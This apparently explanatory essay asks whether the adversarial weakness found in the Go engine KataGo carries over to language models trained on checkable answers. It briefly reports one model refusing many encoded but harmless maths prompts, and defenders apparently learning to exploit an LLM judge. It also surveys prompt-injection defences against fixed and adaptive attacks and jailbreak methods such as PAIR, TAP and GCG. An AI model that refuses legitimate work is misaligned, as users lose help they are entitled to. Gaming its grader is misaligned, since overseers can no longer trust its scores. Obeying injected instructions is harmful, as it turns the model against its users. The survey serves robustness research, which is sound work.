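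PSRO and leagues with exploiters seem the most promising of these methods for Go, because they are designed to create situations that self-play rarely covers. Regularisation and CFR mainly address the need to stay unpredictable and the cycles this causes, and those probably aren't KataGo's problem. No one appears to have trained a strong Go engine from scratch with any of these alternatives and then attacked it.

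### Is self-play to blame, or training on wins?

The adversary is the best evidence that the fault lies in self-play. It learned to capture rings from the same reward as KataGo, with a much smaller network. The main difference was that its opponent kept making mistakes with rings, which gave it plenty of practice. KataGo also learned to stop the original attack, with no change to the reward, once its training included enough ring positions. Wins and losses evidently contain the necessary information, provided the right positions come up.

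On this view, it's unfair to conclude much about training on wins from engines that only played themselves. A training method designed to find an engine's weaknesses could use the same reward and might produce a much sounder player.

But the adversary also shows the limits of training on wins. It learned to beat KataGo but remained too weak to beat a novice. Training against KataGo instead of itself gave it different blind spots, which were far worse than KataGo's against ordinary players. Every training method has to select which games are played, and the reward scores only those games.

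Training on games from other sources didn't solve the problem either. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned only from human games and still misjudged rings. The nine rounds of attack and defence gave the engine many ring positions to learn from, but it still lost to new ring attacks. The problem is therefore partly that the engine has difficulty generalising from one ring to another, and partly that rings are rare in self-play.

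Defenders of training on wins can reply that those nine rounds came late, when the engine already misjudged rings, and that each new adversary trained against only one victim at a time. An engine that faced exploiters from the beginning might learn a better general rule. This is a reasonable hope, and the Go experiments don't rule it out, but they include no example of it working.

A fair test would be to train two engines with the same network, reward and total compute, one by plain self-play and the other in a league with exploiters. Researchers could then measure how much compute a new adversary needs to beat each engine at 4,096 visits. If the league engine took far more compute to beat, self-play would be the main cause of the weakness. If both were about equally easy to beat, the more likely cause would be the way these networks generalise.

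## Does the result carry over to language models trained on checkable answers?

The Go result carries over in part. Language models trained on checkable answers can also score very well on average but fail on inputs their training rarely covered. However, their training differs from Go self-play in ways that should prevent some of these failures. Nobody appears to have repeated the full Go experiment on a language model by training a new attacker against the finished model and measuring how often the attacker wins.

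### What the Go researchers infer

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* argues that Go should be a good place to build a robust system, because engines are far stronger than people, an opponent can only make legal moves, and better defence doesn't have to weaken average play. Since three defences failed even in Go, the paper concludes that robustness in open-ended applications "will likely be even more challenging".

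Its firmest claim is that developers can't assume that high average performance plus simple defences will be enough. It is more cautious about whether greater capability will solve the problem in other domains, and recommends measuring this. *Beyond the Board* likewise says only that the difficulty in Go "suggests" greater difficulty in real-world settings. Neither paper makes a specific claim about language models trained on checkable answers.

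This is reasonable as a warning, but Go is the harder case in some respects. The adversary can steer the game over more than a hundred moves, and capturing a single group can decide it. Someone who asks a language model one maths question has much less control. How well the analogy holds therefore depends on how language models learn and who chooses their inputs.

### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with tests, formal proofs and game results as suitable areas. KataGo's reward was also verifiable by that definition, because it was trained on wins.

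Before this stage, the model has learned from a large body of text. During this stage, it receives a question, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. The program returns a reward r of 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, and training adjusts the model to raise the average reward.

A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares them. Answer i gets the score

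Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If two answers out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

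### How it differs from self-play

KataGo's own moves determine which positions it trains on. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), people usually collect the problems in advance, so a model's blind spot can't keep a problem out of the training set. The reference answers don't depend on the model's skill either, so a checker with the right answer marks a wrong sum as wrong even if the model always makes that error, whereas a self-play result can confirm a mistake that both sides make.

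This removes one cause of the Go failure but leaves the problem of coverage. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard RLVR rewards correct answers only when the prompt and any partial solution in it are reliable, so the model gets no direct practice at noticing errors in what it is given.

**Earlier training.** KataGo's network started from random weights and was trained only on Go, while a language model has been trained on text about many subjects before RLVR begins. According to earlier work that *JudgeRLVR* (2026) summarises, RLVR mainly makes a model more likely to use good lines of reasoning that it could already produce. If so, much of what the model does with an unfamiliar problem comes from the broader training. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that RLVR generalises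 better than imitating example solutions alone, but *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) notes that researchers have focused on average performance and paid little attention to altered prompts.

The Go scoring program can't credit the wrong winner. A maths checker is less reliable, because it has to find the answer in the model's text, put it into a standard form and decide whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that an error in any of these steps may lead the checker to penalise a correct answer or reward an incorrect one. Code can also pass weak tests without being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls passing the check with a wrong solution the "only failure mode" of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). That is too optimistic, because KataGo lost to the ring attack even though its training games were scored correctly.

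Self-play includes an opponent, even if it is a copy of the engine, while RLVR on a fixed set of problems has none. This may not matter for a student who wants help with algebra, because nobody is choosing the questions to make the model fail. It matters for an agent that reads emails or web pages, since an attacker may have written some of them. A model could do well with the student's questions and badly with the attacker's emails, so its reliability in each setting needs separate evidence.

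### Altered problems without an attacker

The tests in this group change a problem's wording, format or numbers, but nobody trains an attacker to find the most damaging change. The commercial models tested went through several kinds of training, so we can't tell from the results how much RLVR contributed.

Language models did poorly in early tests. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that in GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test based on school maths problems, adding one clause that only seemed relevant cut accuracy by up to 65%. Other researchers attributed such drops partly to models memorising the published problems.

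Stronger models now cope with much of this variation. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) rewrote problems from the American maths competition AIME in 13 ways, such as reversing the words, writing the text in a zigzag or interleaving two problems. The mathematics stayed the same, and each prompt explained how to decode the text. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the prompts, which is a failure to answer rather than a mistake in reasoning.

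Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did much worse. Their accuracy fell by up to 54% on average across the 13 changes, and by up to 100% on some. Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it reached a limit of 32,000 tokens (word fragments), so some of these failures may have been unfinished answers. But the open-weight models also became less accurate on ordinary problems when they had to solve several others first in the same answer.

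Commercial models can differ sharply. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict the output of 684 short Python programs, using each program's published input and ten altered ones.

| Model | Published inputs correct | Altered inputs correct | Programs with every input correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |
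| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro look equally good on the published inputs, but GPT-5.2 falls behind even the much smaller GPT-5 Nano on the altered ones. GPT-5.2 got all ten altered inputs right for 56% of programs. If its errors had been spread evenly, that figure would have been only about 10%, so the errors cluster in particular programs. Spiess and colleagues used the default settings, under which some models may reason for longer than others, and this could account for part of the gap.

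Gemini 3 Pro also had a weakness that this table doesn't show. It named the right error only 49% of the time when an altered input made a program crash, compared with 72% for GPT-5 Nano and 15% for GPT-5.2. The prompt asked for an output value, so the models may have invented one to fit the requested format. A person who understood the program could still have pointed out that it would crash.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 with reasoning mode on lost about 15 percentage points to keyboard typos, the largest loss of any frontier configuration tested. The samples had only 100 questions, and some typos may have removed information that reasoning could not recover.

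Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* that rewording one olympiad problem reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy on it from 100% to 60%, and that adding typos to another reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. They chose these examples to show that their method can find weaknesses, so the size of the drops isn't typical.

They also tested whether a model's internals can be used to predict which correct answers are fragile. For one 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier using internal activations was right at most 58% of the time, and one using signs of uncertainty during reasoning was right at most 69% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

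### Does scale close the gap?

Larger models resist some kinds of error much better. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted mistakes into reasoning that models then had to continue. The models' robustness score for arithmetic mistakes rose from about 0.4 for the smallest to between 0.8 and 0.9 for those above 500 billion parameters. Robustness to unit-conversion mistakes improved only about a third as steeply. The sizes of the commercial models are estimates, but the difference between small and large models is too big for this to matter much.

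Language models have also improved rapidly on trick questions. Claude Fable has a reported score of 81.9% on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions designed to be easy for people, close to the 83.7% average of nine human participants. On the benchmark's website, the statement that people outperform every model tested is now crossed out.

Research mathematics gives a further reason to doubt that language models fail whenever a problem is new. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. No training set contained the answer to an open problem. However, one correct proof settles such a problem even after a thousand failed attempts, while a reliable system has to succeed nearly every time.

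*Humanity's First Exam* tests this second ability directly. It has 544 questions in families of four, each with an original and close variants. The questions are easy for people and cover tasks such as counting mugs in a picture, doing simple arithmetic and following formatting instructions. Each of the 18 models tested had repeated tries.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average score fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. On average, they were inconsistent on about 19 of the 136 families.

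The test somewhat exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because an original question was included only if at least one of a panel of five models got it wrong. Mistakes in visual perception also account for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. The results are therefore less worrying for a model that only solves written maths problems.

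These failures also differ from KataGo's. With several tries, the top five models could solve at least one problem in every family, so they usually had the ability but didn't use it reliably. Taking the most common of several answers might correct a language model's occasional errors, but it wouldn't correct a consistent error like KataGo's.

Occasional failures matter more when someone is trying to cause them. If a model fails on 3% of tries, independently each time, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

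### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Defences for language-model agents, like the repaired Go engines, have stopped known attacks but failed against new ones. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, to redirect it from the user's task. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, first with fixed attack texts and then with attacks that adapted to each defended agent. The attacker learned only whether an attempt had succeeded, which is less than the Go adversary could see.

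In the clearest case, PIGuard, a filter built to detect these attacks, stopped all the fixed ones on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Of the five defences that almost completely stopped the fixed attacks on this agent, only Progent also held up against the adaptive ones. Ma and colleagues also cite a study by Nasr and colleagues (2026) in which attackers with access to the model's weights, full knowledge of the defence and large amounts of compute raised the success rate above 90% against many published defences.

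GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so the 28% figure is weak evidence about current ones. More generally, a low success rate for fixed attacks doesn't show that a defence is secure. The most successful defences limit what the agent is allowed to do, so they don't have to recognise every malicious text. The hand-written patch against the pass attack similarly restricted when KataGo could pass.

These experiments concern security rather than wrong answers to checkable problems. They support the Go researchers' point about testing against attackers who adapt, but they don't show that RLVR caused the weakness.

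### Training against misleading reasoning

Li and colleagues' experiment is closer to Go because it keeps the checkable reward and adds an opponent. They took problems that a model had solved in all four attempts, cut off one of its correct solutions partway, and replaced the next part with a plausible mistake. The model then had to continue from the mistake and still reach the right answer.

Four open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters rarely recovered from inserted mistakes, although they had just solved the same problems. Li and colleagues then trained each model in two roles. It earned a reward as the "polluter" when the mistake it inserted led to a wrong final answer, and as the "agent" when it reached the right answer anyway.

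At first, the agent recovered so rarely that whole groups of answers earned no reward, which gave GRPO no training signal. The researchers therefore also trained it to imitate short repairs, written either by GPT-5 or by the model itself after seeing the correct and corrupted versions side by side. The table shows how often the models recovered from mistakes that GPT-5 inserted into school maths solutions.

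| Model | Before training | Two-role training only | With GPT-5's repairs | With the model's own repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4% | 34.4% | 52.7% | 95.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3% | 36.7% | 56.0% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8% | 40.5% | 61.4% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 66.9% | 98.7% |

The full method also improved accuracy on unaltered problems, from 84.9% to 93.7% for the largest model. As in Go, training on the original reward hadn't prepared the models for a kind of situation they seldom met, and they improved once training included it. But most of the gain came from imitating repairs, so the reward wasn't enough by itself.

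This is a better result than any of the Go defences achieved, but the test was easier. GPT-5 hadn't been a polluter in training, so the models faced an unfamiliar source of mistakes. However, unlike the new Go adversaries, it hadn't trained against the finished models. The 98.7% could fall against an attacker that had, as the repaired Go engines' results did.

Larger models may also have starting scores above 12% to 15%, given how much robustness improved with size in *Fragile Thoughts*. But Li and colleagues cite an earlier test in which stronger models were sometimes worse at recovering from misleading reasoning.

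### Training an attacker and a defender together

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGame, a method that trains two separate language models at the same time. One model, the attacker, rewrites requests without changing their meaning, trying to get the other model, the defender, to help with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. The defender learns to refuse the harmful requests and help with the harmless ones.

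In Go, the attacker's reward is the reverse of the defender's. The language-model attacker has a different reward, because otherwise it could succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which would be useless as a test of safety.

The next table gives the share of attacks that produced harmful answers. The first row covers a fixed set of prompts, and the others cover automated methods that adapt to the model under test. PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts, while GCG uses the model's weights to find strings that needn't be readable.

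| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B, original | After AdvGame | Llama3.1-8B, original | After AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |

AdvGame greatly reduced the success of every attack, including adaptive ones it hadn't trained against. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the Go results, in which a defence works only against the attacks used to train it. The protection was weakest against GCG, whose strings look least like the training attacks. Adaptive attacks still succeeded more often than the fixed prompts.

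With the defence, the share of harmless requests that Llama answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9% in one test but rose slightly in another. In the first test, Qwen's share fell less, from 100% to 94.4%.

Paulus and colleagues also trained Qwen against an attacker that didn't improve. This made little difference on the fixed prompts in the table, where the rate of harmful answers was 5.1%, compared with 4.7% when the attacker kept adapting. On another set of prompts, WildJailbreak, the rate was 16.6%, compared with 8.5%. An adapting attacker seems to produce a broader defence, as supporters of exploiters in Go training would expect.

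AdvGame can't show what a clear reward achieves, because another language model judges the answers. When that judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs, harmful answers on the fixed prompts rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. The researchers think the models had learned to exploit the judge. They also ran the outside attacks with default settings and didn't report training a new attacker against the finished defender. That test, on a task with checkable answers, would be the closest equivalent to the KataGo experiments.
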